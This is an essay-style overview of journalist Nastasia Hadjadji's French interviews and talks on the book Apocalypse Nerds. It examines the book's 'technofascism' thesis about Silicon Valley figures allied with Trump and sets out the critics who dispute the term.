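# Nastasia Hadjadji's French interviews and debates on Apocalypse Nerds

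## The book, its authors and where Hadjadji presented it

Nastasia Hadjadji is a French journalist who writes about the political economy of digital technology, including who owns it, who pays for it and what politics its owners favour. She and her colleague Olivier Tesquet wrote *Apocalypse Nerds: Comment les techno-fascistes ont pris le pouvoir* ("How the technofascists took power"), which Éditions Divergences published in September 2025. They argue that part of the American technology elite now shares power with Donald Trump and is using it against liberal democracy. They use "technofascism" to mean the combination of an authoritarian kind of libertarianism with a fascist-leaning use of state power. They have since explained and defended the argument on French podcasts, in one long printed interview and at public talks.

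Tesquet works in the investigative unit of the weekly magazine Télérama and has long reported on surveillance technology. Hadjadji's work is spread across more outlets. Nuits Sonores' *Nastasia Hadjadji*, a speaker profile from a Lyon festival where she appeared shortly before the book came out, lists Le Monde, Libération, the magazine Usbek & Rica, the programme Tracks and the newsletter Synth. Synth and most of her work belong to what the French call *technocritique*, a tradition of political criticism of technology.

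### From Bitcoin to technofascism

Hadjadji's first book, *No Crypto* (Divergences, 2023), was about Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. A cryptocurrency runs on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that anyone can download and that no bank keeps. Its defenders promise freedom through decentralisation, which appealed to people after governments rescued the banks with public money in 2008. Hadjadji argues that the industry delivers nearly the opposite. *Au cœur de l'envoûtement capitaliste*, Haupterl's chapter-by-chapter review for the Marxist journal Contretemps, reports that five companies control 85 percent of the Bitcoin network's computing power. It also reports that El Salvador spent 425 million dollars on its scheme to make bitcoin an official currency, and that almost nobody uses the resulting payment system.

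Hadjadji's argument about bitcoin mining in Texas is typical of her approach. Bitcoin "miners" are firms whose computers validate transactions in return for new coins, and they use a great deal of electricity. She says Texans pay for them through tax breaks, higher electricity prices and the compensation the state gives miners for switching off in a heatwave, and also face actual or threatened blackouts when the miners stay on. In 2026 she made much the same complaint about AI data centres and household electricity bills.

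The chapter on ideas is the most relevant to the later book. The cypherpunks were programmers who wanted to use encryption to protect private life from the state. In Hadjadji's account, they drew closer from the late 1980s to the American libertarians, whose objections to the state were mostly about markets. Julian Assange, later famous for WikiLeaks, and Marc Andreessen, later one of the crypto industry's chief financiers, were both on the cypherpunk mailing list, which started in 1992. In Haupterl's retelling, the counterculture lost whatever was emancipatory in it when it met the libertarians. Hadjadji uses this history to explain why cryptocurrency appealed to the investor Peter Thiel, to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and to the French far-right politician Éric Zemmour. She reads "decentralisation" as a code word for a world in which deregulated markets organise collective life.

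Three years later, Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026) spoke at length to the online review La Grande Conversation in *L’avenir du technofascisme*, where Hadjadji again described people who want the market to "orchestrate" society. She said she had begun the work in her crypto book, and that crypto had held her attention because Andreessen, Thiel and Elon Musk all took part in the boom.

She also told the history more bluntly. Moments after describing "neighbourly" relations and marriages of convenience between reactionary thought and the technology world, she said the coders of the Californian counterculture had been right-wing anarchists since the end of the 1960s, who read Ayn Rand and the Austrian economists and were libertarian about both drugs and regulation. (The printed text calls them "cyberpunks", presumably a slip for cypherpunks.) If the movement was libertarian from the start, the alliance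 with Trump looks almost like a return to its origins, whereas Silicon Valley's politics might have turned out differently if libertarians captured a mixed movement in the 1980s and 1990s. The names and dates in Haupterl's summary fit the story of a capture better.

At least one of Haupterl's objections to *No Crypto* is also relevant to its successor. Haupterl finds little ethnographic research in the book and cites work on Argentina, where ordinary people use cryptocurrencies to gain some independence from state rules. Haupterl adds that such uses do not automatically bring equality or justice, but they complicate the picture of pure predation. The 2026 interview, too, is mostly about owners, investors and ideologues, with little about users. Haupterl also notes that Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, cut its energy consumption by nearly 100 percent by changing how it validates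 transactions, and that this did not change Hadjadji's verdict. She replies that greener equipment usually leads to more equipment, which is a reasonable economic argument but hardly answers a fall that large.

Hadjadji's earlier work also dealt with the state. In February 2024, Marx (2024) talked with her in *France's Start-Up Nation Is a Neoliberal Hell*, an episode of the English-language podcast Tech Won't Save Us, about President Emmanuel Macron's plan to run France like a start-up and how it served to justify cuts to the welfare state. Macron took the company as a model for government. By her account, the people in *Apocalypse Nerds* go much further and want companies to compete with governments and take over their work.

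### The thesis and the title

Hadjadji told La Grande Conversation that she and Tesquet first wanted to debunk the idea that Silicon Valley is uniformly progressive. In outline, they argue that a reactionary current has long existed there and that its present form is paleolibertarianism, which joins free-market economics to a conservative and hierarchical view of society. In their account, this current found an executive with the same enemies in Trump's second administration. Its method, as Hadjadji put it, is to hollow out the state rather than overthrow it. The welfare state disappears, while the repressive apparatus survives, partly automated and partly in private hands. Nations then have to compete with privately founded territories for capital and residents, until national sovereignty is one product among others.

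Announcements by the authors' hosts show what sympathetic readers take from the book. Café-Librairie Michèle Firk's *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"* (2025), announcing a talk at a bookshop in Montreuil, outside Paris, presents technofascism as a set of techniques of government more than a unified doctrine. In this account, libertarians who fear the state are offered the chance to empty it and replace it with algorithms and conversational AI. AUBP's *How technofascists took power* (2025), announcing a talk at the Bains des Pâquis, a public bathing place in Geneva, describes the state as reprogramming itself like a start-up.

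The subtitle of Apocalypse Nerds puts the seizure of power in the past tense. The Montreuil bookshop quotes a more cautious line from the book, which begins "Our nightmares are still only their dreams" and then describes that world as a seed. Hadjadji does both in the interview, sometimes describing a government already in place and sometimes a project that its backers are still financing.

Hadjadji readily acknowledged that many other books cover the same subject. She credited the historian Sylvie Laurent, whose short book *La Contre-révolution californienne* traces Silicon Valley's links with eugenicists and defenders of racial and gender hierarchies. In Quebec, Durand Folco (2026), in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, counts *Apocalypse Nerds* among the recent works that deepened the concept of technofascism for academic use, a fair sign of the book's standing given that two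 journalists wrote it.

Hadjadji gave several explanations for the title in the same interview. One was that it is a nod to *Apocalypse Now*, Francis Ford Coppola's film about the Vietnam War. The interview took place after 3 January 2026, when American forces bombed Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and the pictures reminded her of the film.

The word "apocalypse" in the title comes from a Financial Times article by Thiel, who used it in the Greek sense of a revelation rather than a final catastrophe. In Hadjadji's reading, Thiel wants to bring the world the instruments of such a revelation, which could lead to a new, anti-democratic political order whose beginnings he is already funding. She connects this with Palantir, the surveillance company Thiel co-founded, which is named after the stones in *The Lord of the Rings* that let their users see distant things.

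Hadjadji and Tesquet interpret the religious language differently. Tesquet hears real anxiety in it, and said that men who foresee the collapse of civilisation are often thinking of their own end. Hadjadji answered that her reading was "more Marxist". She argued that talk of the Bible and the Antichrist distracts from a strategy of financial conquest, above all from the defence contracts that Palantir and the big platforms are after. Tesquet later gave the etymology of "apocalypse" as the stretch "between time and its end", and said the word therefore describes venture capital well, since investors lose ninety-nine bets and get rich on the hundredth. The Greek word actually means an uncovering, as Hadjadji said.

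### The people and the company

Five men recur in her account. Thiel, who made his first fortune with the payment company PayPal, is the one with philosophical ambitions, which have drawn attention in France. Boussac (2026) recounts in *Cartographie des cyber-réacs* that the Institut de France received him on 26 January 2026, after a series of seminars on the future of democracy, and that the visit made plenty of news. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, owns the social network X and led Trump's campaign of cuts to the federal administration in early 2025. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and wrote the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

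Curtis Yarvin is a blogger and the best-known voice of the Dark Enlightenment, a movement that rejects the political legacy of the Enlightenment. He wants a monarch to run the country like a chief executive. J.D. Vance, the vice-president, was a bestselling author before entering politics. Thiel put millions of dollars into Vance's successful 2022 Senate campaign, and Tesquet calls Vance a political creation of Thiel's.

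Palantir sells software that police forces, intelligence services, armies and large companies use to combine their data and search it for people, threats or targets. It started after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with early money from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund, and it now works with ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Tesquet said more about the company than Hadjadji did, and he stressed how hard it is for a customer to leave. He said that in a dispute with the New York police, Palantir could let the contract end because the police would keep their data but lose the means to interpret it.

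### The appearances

Hadjadji presented the book on two podcasts whose episodes are available to listeners. Trench Tech, a show about ethics in technology, recorded its episode in the month the book was published. Spectre's *Le techno-fascisme, stade suprême du capitalisme ?* is the sixtieth episode of Minuit dans le siècle, a fortnightly programme about fascism. Its title plays on Lenin's description of imperialism as the highest stage of capitalism. The third interview, in La Grande Conversation, is the only one in text form.

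| Date | Outlet | Host | Format | Text or recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2025 (recording) | Trench Tech | Cyrille Chaudoit and Mick Levy | Podcast conversation with both authors | Recording |
| 19 January 2026 (publication) | La Grande Conversation | Jean-Louis Missika and Henri Verdier | Long interview with both authors | Text |
| Undated, after the book came out | Spectre, Minuit dans le siècle no. 60 | Ugo Palheta | Podcast conversation with both authors | Recording |

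Hadjadji and Tesquet also spoke in public in Geneva on 28 September 2025 and in Montreuil on 8 October. Tesquet was with her at every appearance, so it is easy to attribute his statements to her, or hers to him. The printed interview, which names each speaker, is therefore the best guide to her own views. Arrêt sur images, a subscription site that specialises in media criticism, later made a programme about the French side of the subject, *Technofascisme, made in France*, but its public listing names no guests.

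Her hosts came mostly from the critical left and from the small world of French writing on technology and ethics, and the podcasters had made up their minds about technofascism before recording. Trench Tech introduced its episode by stating that technofascism "is no longer a hypothesis", and titled the opening part "unmasking the monster". Gérald Holubowicz, a regular columnist on the show, also runs Synth, the newsletter to which Hadjadji contributes. He has since published an interactive map in *La nébuleuse du technofascisme* that places more than 170 people and organisations under that label.

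Palheta's programme is openly antifascist and aims to study fascism without separating that study from the struggle against it. Spectre, the donation-funded platform that hosts it, describes its podcasts as militant. Palheta called the book important and wanted to discuss the technofascists as a fraction of the bourgeoisie and a symptom of changes in capitalism, which is close to Hadjadji's own "more Marxist" reading. The Montreuil bookshop used the phrase "sinister gallery of nerds", which gives an idea of the tone there.

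La Grande Conversation is the review of the centre-left think tank Terra Nova. Missika is a sociologist of the media and a former deputy mayor of Paris, and Verdier was France's ambassador for digital affairs. In a book they wrote together, they propose calling the big technology companies "private political institutions", so they already believed that such firms exercise political power. Verdier praised the authors' effort to trace where Trumpism gets its ideas, but both men also argued with them. Missika said that Thiel and Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley and that the other bosses came to support Trump out of pragmatism. Verdier said he sometimes met people who had not opened the book because the word "fascism" on the cover made them think it was a militant tract.

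## Why she uses the word fascism, and who objects

Verdier said that some people don't open the book, but that anyone who reads it sees the authors had precise reasons for choosing the word "fascism". Hadjadji then gave hers. In France, she said, many people think only historians have the standing to use the term, and that everyone else should leave it alone. Many also think fascism belongs to the twentieth century and cannot revive. She rejects both ideas. For her, fascism is a process as well as a regime, and it can restart when circumstances favour it. She thinks some of today's circumstances do, and that they bring it back in hybrid or "mutant" forms, such as technofascism and carbofascism (a politics of unlimited fossil fuel extraction).

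Hadjadji said she was drawing on existing theories of fascism but did not name any. The best known is that of the American historian Robert Paxton. In *The Anatomy of Fascism* (2004), he described five stages in which fascist movements form, take root in a political system, seize power, exercise it, and finally either radicalise or decline. On this view, one can recognise fascism well before a fascist regime exists, as Hadjadji's argument requires. But Paxton also expects a mass party of militant nationalists, a condition she did not mention.

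None of Hadjadji's interviewers was a historian of fascism. The closest was Palheta of Spectre, a sociologist. But she said that Fred Turner, a Stanford historian of Silicon Valley's counterculture, is glad Europeans speak of technofascism because a European voice on the subject carries weight in the United States.

### Two definitions

Hadjadji defined technofascism as the way technological modernity and its tools reshape historical fascism and, above all, drive a counter-revolution against the institutions of political modernity. She put the nation-state first among those institutions, followed by democratic deliberation and liberal democracy in general. In her account, technofascists complain that deliberation is slow and requires compromise, and that elected representatives stand between the people and the decision. They conclude that democracy is inefficient and even call it "dysgenic",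 a eugenicist's term for whatever supposedly degrades a population's inherited quality. They want to get rid of it as a relic.

Calling democracy "dysgenic" implies a biological ranking of human beings, which is much closer to the fascism of the 1930s than finding democracy slow, as plenty of managers and technocrats do without being called fascists. But Hadjadji quoted nobody who calls democracy dysgenic. Tesquet had earlier described Silicon Valley's interest in made-to-order children and optimised bloodlines as openly eugenicist. That is evidence of eugenics in the milieu, but it does not establish that these men reject democracy on eugenic grounds.

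Tesquet gives the shorter definition, in which authoritarian libertarianism meets a fascist-leaning exercise of power. Unlike Hadjadji's, it requires an alliance between a libertarian elite and a government, here Trump's, that takes practices and imagery from historical fascism. The difference matters for the Network State, Balaji Srinivasan's proposal for new, privately founded countries that begin as online communities. If such a community bought land and made its own laws without help from Washington, it would seem to be technofascist by Hadjadji's definition, since it uses technology against the nation-state, but only authoritarian libertarian by Tesquet's. In the interview, Hadjadji and Tesquet call the planners of such countries technofascists, so in practice they both use Hadjadji's wider definition.

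### Rebirth without a nation

Hadjadji and Tesquet also test the label by looking for features that recur from one form of fascism to the next. Tesquet conceded that nobody in the Trump administration identifies with twentieth-century fascism or Nazism, but he argued that the constants remain: ways of using power, patterns of thought, designated enemies and a break with democratic modernity. The concession does little to weaken his argument, because few politicians anywhere have wanted the label since 1945.

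The most important of these constants is what the British historian Roger Griffin calls palingenesis, or rebirth. Tesquet explained it as the regeneration of "the political or national body" through purification. He finds it on the religious right and among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind. Later in the conversation, Hadjadji said that Trump's promise to restore America expresses an idea of regeneration that fits very well with fascism.

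Griffin, however, defines fascism as a populist ultranationalism with a myth of rebirth at its core. Trump's movement fits both parts reasonably well, but the technology elite fits only the myth of rebirth. When Verdier asked whether the technology elite's enemies were the nation, the rule of law and social rights, Hadjadji answered "Absolutely." People who want to make nations obsolete are hard to describe as ultranationalist. Tesquet's phrase "political or national" avoids this problem, but it also covers many revolutionary and religious movements that promised to purify a community and start again.

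*Apocalypse Nerds* comes close to admitting the difficulty in another passage. It compares the national conservatives' idea of the nation, as an organic community not open to debate, with the Nazi *Volksgemeinschaft*, or people's community. For the technology elite it coins "Grokgemeinschaft", after Musk's chatbot Grok. Membership would depend on technical performance and partly on biological selection, not on nationality or culture. The book likens the two communities because both are closed and hierarchical. Tesquet's best example of purification does not depend on a nation either. He cites Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a libertarian theorist whom Yarvin admires, who wrote that a libertarian order would have to physically exclude people with "alternative lifestyles". Hoppe's list includes environmentalists, communists and homosexuals.

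Another objection is that fascists glorified the state while libertarians want to shrink it. Hadjadji answers by citing Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933 and had earlier recommended a strong state with a healthy economy. She sees the repressive apparatus that the technofascists want to keep as Schmitt's strong state.

The philosopher Alberto Toscano supports her on this point, though without mentioning her book. In Contretemps' *Contre le fascisme tardif*, he argues that anyone who defines fascism by worship of the state cannot explain its dealings with anarcho-capitalism. He cites speeches from around the March on Rome in 1922 in which Mussolini identified with the liberals' minimal state. Violence against workers' and peasants' organisations was meant to make that smaller state possible. Toscano also shares Hadjadji's view that fascism is a potential that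 returns in different forms.

Toscano is less helpful to Hadjadji's argument on rebirth. Interwar fascists wanted a "new man" and a national revolution, whereas Toscano finds that most of today's far right asks almost nothing of its followers. Even Trump's remark that American girls should make do with three dolls instead of thirty shocked people. Toscano sees a stronger utopian vision at Palantir, whose chief executive, Alex Karp, wants to fuse technology with national power as in the Manhattan Project. But he calls that vision "hyper-statist", which is hard to reconcile with Hadjadji's account of people who hollow out the state.

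### What the word leaves out

The definition of fascism as a "process" is too loose when applied to carbofascism. Missika asked Hadjadji whether she meant extractivism, and she said yes. She described a short-sighted belief that we should pump all the oil and gas, speed up growth and ignore the damage to workers and the living world, because technology will solve problems as they arise. That belief may well be ruinous, but her description includes no rebirth, purification, designated enemy or attack on elections, and it could fit a parliamentary democracy with a large oil industry. If carbofascism is a mutation of fascism, she needs to explain which features of fascism it keeps.

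Other writers have also coined compound terms for fascism. Guillaud (2026), in *Défaire le fascisme de la fin des temps*, reviews a book by Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor on "end times fascism". In Organizing My Thoughts' *Traitors to the Earth*, one of the two explains that the term refers to political figures steeped in a religious or quasi-religious story about the coming apocalypse. That description overlaps with much of *Apocalypse Nerds* and includes some of the same people. The labels cannot all name separate kinds of fascism, though they can all be useful as descriptions.

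Hadjadji does limit her use of the word fascism in practice. She criticised Macron's "start-up nation" as neoliberal, though it has some traits of fascism as she defines it, such as impatience with slow institutions. In her work, Macron seems to differ from Thiel in that he governs through the nation-state, while Thiel would like to see it superseded. A stricter version of her definition would require both hostility to democratic government itself and a promise of rebirth through removing some group of people. Trump's movement and Hoppe's writings would be strong candidates. The definition would exclude the oil industry and an investor who only wanted low taxes and a private city.

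### The critics

The most dismissive critic is Éric Sadin, a French philosopher of technology. He told Libération (2025), a month after the book came out, that the fashionable notion of "techno-fascism" was staggeringly simplistic. He said fascism is a century old and means the authoritarian imposition of a single order. Today he sees a coalition of interests, in which technology companies want profits, politicians believe digital innovation is capitalism's bright future, employers and public bodies want to cut costs, and billions of users like the convenience and distraction. He thinks it childish to point at the big bad wolves of tech.

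Sadin attacked the term without naming Hadjadji's book. His historical test is weak because, as the authors point out, the Nazi regime was itself full of rival factions. His remark about users is better, since Hadjadji's definition covers ideologues and the institutions they attack, but hardly covers people who simply like the product.

Grégory Chatonsky, an artist who works with digital technology, also criticises the term in *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*, without naming *Apocalypse Nerds*. He accepts that "technofascism" correctly describes some surface events, but objects that it treats fascism as a content and technology as its container, as though Yarvin's ideas had merely happened to spread through social networks. He argues that this makes the prefix "techno-" decorative, since the political form it describes has not changed.

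Chatonsky's alternative, "vectofascism", starts from the way machine-learning systems represent people, words and images as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The systems place similar items close together in a mathematical space called latent space. Chatonsky argues that users of X can form a political force without gathering in one place or watching the same spectacle, as the crowds at Nuremberg did, because algorithms bring their attention together even though each user receives a different feed. He adds that the same systems produce so much contradictory information that opponents can no longer agree on the terms of their argument.

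This is a useful account of propaganda on a platform, and it identifies a gap in Tesquet's definition, which mentions no technology except the industry its libertarians come from. It is a weaker objection to Hadjadji's definition, in which technological tools reshape fascism as well as carry it. Chatonsky also says that people who use the term mistakenly treat technology as a neutral instrument, and that they mistakenly follow the philosopher Martin Heidegger in treating its essence as a threat to humanity. These mistakes are nearly opposite, so although different writers may make each one, a single concept can hardly rest on both.

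Chatonsky overreaches when he turns to Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Chatonsky reads this as formalising a mathematical relation between variables in an optimisation space. But Thiel's essay complained about voters, in particular about welfare recipients and women getting the vote. This is an old reactionary argument, and the idea of vectors isn't needed to explain it. Chatonsky also hasn't dropped the older word altogether. In Luma's filmed conversation *Discussion avec Norman Ajari et Grégory Chatonsky*, he and the philosopher Norman Ajari draw on both concepts.

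The sociologist Irénée Régnauld is closer to Hadjadji and belongs to the same technocritical milieu. The introduction to his book *La sommation technologique* (La Fabrique, September 2026) cites *Apocalypse Nerds* for the word "technofascism" and does not argue against the book. He complains that, in the wider debate, attention to Trump, Musk and Thiel lets the French believe that the problem comes from elsewhere. He finds the same temptation in France, "from the extreme centre to the far right". His examples include French police's illegal use of facial recognition and a 2024 speech in which Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, used the word "simplification" twenty-four times while promoting AI in public administration.

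Hors Série's *Un technofascisme à la française* (2026), which announces a broadcast interview with Régnauld, names the conservative billionaire Pierre-Édouard Stérin and the essayists Laurent Alexandre and Olivier Babeau among the people involved. In *Critiquer le technofascisme et la technocritique avec Irénée Régnauld*, Saliou (2026) connects his survey of the French scene with the 2027 presidential election.

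The objection applies only partly to Hadjadji. In the January interview, she said that French rules on political funding prevent donors from writing the blank cheques they write in America, and Tesquet talked about Stérin. But they mostly treated France as a place American methods might reach. Régnauld thinks French governments prepared the ground themselves, a view closer to Hadjadji's earlier work on Macron than to *Apocalypse Nerds*.

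Régnauld uses the word more loosely than Hadjadji does. When Lefèvre (2026) asked him for a definition in *La technologie n'est pas intrinsèquement fasciste*, he began with public systems that select and monitor people. By that standard, a harsh welfare office with good software might count as fascist. The interview's title, "Technology is not intrinsically fascist", quotes Régnauld. Hadjadji's definition is compatible with it, because she speaks of technology reshaping a fascism that already existed. Régnauld also recalls that French opponents of nuclear power spoke of "electro-fascism" in the 1970s. In 1976 several hundred riot police moved against a protest camp near the site of the Superphénix reactor, and four people were injured. The protesters had good reason to complain of secrecy and force, but France built its reactors and remained a democracy, which is a reason to be cautious with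 compound terms like "electro-fascism".

In *Qu'est-ce que la technocritique ?*, Allier and Lapière-Bourrély (2026) respond to Régnauld as historians, defending technocritique and its attention to the material side of technology. Their disagreement with him is not about the word fascism.

Durand Folco, who teaches at Saint Paul University in Ottawa, adopts "technofascism" without examining the argument of *Apocalypse Nerds*. He calls the phenomenon a new form of neofascism, not simply a repeat of Hitler or Mussolini, and traces it to two ideologies. The first is paleoconservatism, held by Trump's populist wing, which combines traditional values with protectionism and a dislike of foreign wars. The second is the technology elite's neoreactionary accelerationism, which comes from Yarvin and the British philosopher Nick Land and aims to speed up capitalism under a technological oligarchy.

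Paleolibertarianism, as the authors describe it, lies somewhere between the two. Tesquet says it emerged when American libertarians, too weak to act alone, moved towards the paleoconservatives in the 1980s and 1990s. Durand Folco separates the two ideologies and assigns each to a different part of the coalition. His account better explains why Trump's voters and Thiel want such different things, while Tesquet's better explains how a libertarian could come to like hierarchy and exclusion.

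Durand Folco also gives more weight to violence. He compares the masked, heavily armed agents of ICE with Mussolini's Blackshirts and the Gestapo, and cites the killing of Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. Even if one rejects the comparison, organised violence belongs in any test for fascism, and Hadjadji's definition does not mention it. When AUBP announced the authors' Geneva talk, it described technofascism as "a distributed, opaque form of power", which is almost the opposite of uniformed men on the street.

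The political scientist Asma Mhalla, whose book Durand Folco cites alongside theirs, leans towards the word "totalitarian" instead. *Cyberpunk. le nouveau système totalitaire*, Citéphilo's notice for her November 2025 talk, says that much of the present is not comparable to the 1920s and 1930s. It also raises the possibility that the United States has already moved beyond technofascism to something else, which the subtitle of her book calls a new totalitarian system.

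## How she says the project works, and whether the alliance can last

Hadjadji describes a project that begins with an alliance between part of Silicon Valley and Trump's base, then weakens the state, and finally weakens the nation itself. She has decent evidence for the early part of this account but much less for the end.

### The reactionary wing

Hadjadji starts with the coders of the Californian counterculture, whom she dates to the end of the 1960s. That is too early for the cypherpunks, whose main tool, public-key encryption, became public only in 1976, so she seems to have merged two generations of coders.

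Her claim that Silicon Valley has an old reactionary tradition doesn't depend on that date, since she also cites George Gilder, a conservative writer on technology who appears in Sylvie Laurent's book. In Hadjadji's paraphrase, Gilder thought women should stay in the kitchen and have children while great entrepreneurs led the digital revolution. Gilder is good evidence that such thinking existed, but not that it was widespread.

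The current now takes the form of paleolibertarianism. Hadjadji contrasted it with ordinary libertarianism, which extends individual freedom to prostitution, gun ownership and drugs. Tesquet said that as the paleolibertarians gained ground, they left Washington's think tanks for the South, particularly the Mises Institute in Alabama. Most technology bosses were already libertarians of some kind, so in his view paleolibertarianism became their centre of gravity "almost mechanically".

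That inference is weak, because a change of doctrine at an institute in Alabama is poor evidence of what executives in California believe. Tesquet himself listed reasons why outsiders long took Silicon Valley for a Democratic stronghold, including how its employees vote and Google's closeness to the State Department under Barack Obama. He thinks these hid the leaders' real views. But executives who got on well with Obama and then with Trump may simply like to be close to power. In the introduction published by La Fabrique, Régnauld treats reactionary modernism as one tendency among others in an industry that does not share a single ideology.

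The Dark Enlightenment is narrower and easier to document. Yarvin began publishing his essays under a pseudonym in 2007, and Nick Land gave the movement its name in a 2012 essay. According to La Vie des idées (2026), Yarvin wants to replace democracy with a company-state that individuals join by contract. He would first have to abolish the "Cathedral", his name for the journalists, academics and civil servants who, he thinks, support liberal democracy out of self-interest.

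Verdier asked whether a tradition had really passed from Joseph de Maistre, the counter-revolutionary of the 1790s, to these men, or whether Apocalypse Nerds made the connection for its intellectual beauty. Hadjadji answered that they do belong to the European reaction against the French Revolution, and that Thiel draws on it. Yarvin's link to the White House is more direct. Durand Folco reports that Vance acknowledged in a 2024 interview that Yarvin had greatly influenced his thinking.

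### Enemies in common

Hadjadji called Trump's coalition an improbable team. She says its leaders are an "aristocracy of techno-capital", men who hope to use machines to overcome the limits of the body and the planet. Its base wants national sovereignty and fewer foreign entanglements. She said that naming common enemies holds the two groups together, and that Trump's list includes the radical left, Greta Thunberg, Obama and immigrants. Tesquet agreed that a shared adversary is enough to justify a "tactical alliance" for demolition. He and Hadjadji both see Vance as the go-between.

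Tesquet explained the book's comparison with *Behemoth* after Verdier brought it up. Franz Neumann, a German jurist in exile, published *Behemoth* in 1942 and described the Third Reich as a set of competing factions behind a façade of unity. Tesquet reads Neumann as saying that the regime drew its strength from organising that conflict, and that the Führer's job was to make the factions coexist. But Neumann gave Hitler a smaller role. He thought Hitler's decisions mostly ratified compromises among the party, army, bureaucracy and industry.

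The comparison explains how people who disagree about nearly everything can govern together, but it is less useful for predicting how long their alliance will last. After 1933 no Nazi faction had to worry about losing an election, whereas Trump's factions face one every two years and can blame each other for the result.

Durand Folco argues that such a coalition cannot exist on shared enemies alone and needs a common political vision or a shared story. Yet his view is close to that of Apocalypse Nerds, because he too says the populists and the technology elite have separate ideologies, which he calls complementary. Tesquet gave a reason to doubt that they complement each other. He said the technofascists got a cool reception at a recent National Conservatism conference in the United States because salvation by artificial intelligence competes with salvation by God.

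By the summer of 2026 the quarrel had moved from theology to policy. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) describes a revolt over AI inside Trump's coalition. Common enemies can't hold an alliance together once one side sees the other as an enemy. One of the revolt's leading voices was Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot.

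### Hollowing out the state

Hadjadji says the technofascists weaken the state from inside until it sags under its own weight, but keep its army and police, which they automate and partly privatise. Musk's cuts of early 2025 illustrate this. Introducing its episode with the authors, Spectre noted that the cuts spared the repressive apparatus.

Durand Folco links the same cuts to Yarvin's "butterfly revolution", a plan to seize total executive authority and privatise the government. Yarvin's plan is abrupt and quite open, while Hadjadji describes slow work from within. The cuts could serve either strategy, and they also resemble what small-state Republicans have wanted for decades. To tell which of these explains the cuts, one has to look at what happens to the functions that the state keeps.

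Tesquet developed the example of Palantir. The company was founded on the belief that the intelligence services had failed before the September 2001 attacks and that a private firm could fix the problem. Tesquet recalled that when a Reddit user asked Thiel whether Palantir was a subsidiary of the CIA, Thiel replied that the CIA was a subsidiary of Palantir. Tesquet takes this as Thiel's sincere view, but a joke is weak evidence for that.

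Tesquet is more convincing on how the dependence arises. An agency gives Palantir's software access to its separate databases. The software connects them and ranks people or places as threats or targets. Staff work from those rankings, and after some years they can no longer do the analysis without the company. Tesquet says Palantir means to "devour" the state's sovereign functions (army, police, justice). He connects this with Carl Schmitt's idea that the sovereign is whoever can designate the enemy, and concludes that Palantir is "a theory of the state".

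Hadjadji extended the point to whole populations. She praised the Italian researcher Francesca Bria for her project *The Authoritarian Stack*. It maps how companies combine sources of information and build them into public policy, starting with security and defence. Hadjadji would call it a technofascist stack.

But ranking is different from deciding who counts as an enemy. The Trump administration decided to deport people on a large scale, and federal agents make the arrests. Palantir helps the agents find people to arrest, which is a serious power but a subordinate one. Customers can also leave. Tesquet cited the New York police's dispute with the company as proof of dependence, but the police moved to their own system in 2017.

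### Nations in competition

Hadjadji said the technofascists expect that once states have to compete with private territories, the market will select the sturdiest forms of government and discard the others. Tesquet added that the return to nation-states that the national conservatives demand is only an intermediate stage.

The Network State, which Srinivasan describes in his 2022 book, is the model for what follows. Online communities raise money in cryptocurrency, buy scattered pieces of land around the world, run them as one archipelago on a blockchain and seek diplomatic recognition. Yarvin has a similar scheme, a "patchwork" of small territories that companies own and govern. Residents would be customers, and those who were dissatisfied would move to another patch.

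Verdier mentioned that one such project selects its citizens partly on aesthetic grounds. Hadjadji called this a form of racism, but said the real criterion was capital, because the founders want to attract a financial aristocracy.

Durand Folco's best example of progress so far is Starbase, a Texas village of about 300 people, most of them SpaceX employees, that voted in May 2025 to become a municipality. This gives Musk a good deal of control over local planning, but Starbase is still a company town under Texas law, far from a sovereign country. Durand Folco also cites Trump's 2023 proposal to give federal land to developers for "Freedom Cities", a plan that depends on the federal government.

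Hadjadji saw larger opportunities abroad for these entrepreneurs. She said the American operation in Venezuela and a possible annexation of Greenland could let them take land and resources, build data centres and found free cities. She cited no plan linking the raid on Caracas to such a city. Tesquet explained the raid as open imperialism, in which a nation-state grows stronger by seizing territory. He recalled that Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, had called force the iron law of international relations.

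Palantir doesn't fit this part of the account either. Government customers brought in a little over half of its revenue in 2024, so it needs large, well-funded states and would lose its best clients if those states broke up into patches.

### Belief and money

Hadjadji can answer some of these difficulties with her "more Marxist" reading. If ideology serves "as a veil", as she put it, it doesn't matter much that the doctrines conflict or that nobody has founded a new country.

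Verdier objected that the ideology still works, since it mobilizes masses of people. Tesquet gave belief more weight than Hadjadji did. He cited Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who he said presents venture capital as a way to help bring about the kingdom of God on Earth. Yet he too warned that Thiel's seminars on the Antichrist distract people from his investments, such as a recent one in uranium enrichment, and he agreed with Verdier that one should read these men's portfolios as political manifestos. So Hadjadji and Tesquet disagree more about whether the investors believe what they preach than about what to investigate.

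Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz explained their support for Trump in a July 2024 podcast. In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026), a hostile but detailed account, they complain about the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust, and sound offended that Biden never met them. Horowitz said they had asked at least half a dozen times to see the regulator Gary Gensler. This supports Hadjadji's view, because these are the grievances of investors who wanted better rules and more access.

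It also creates a problem for her definition of technofascism, which depends partly on its adherents' contempt for democracy. If that contempt just hides financial interest, they look more like ordinary oligarchs than fascists. Her term fits only if at least some of them sincerely despise democracy.

### The midterm test

Missika thinks that the technology bosses other than Thiel and Andreessen joined Trump out of pragmatism. In January 2026, he therefore predicted that they would all adapt if the midterm elections were fair and power swung to the Democrats.

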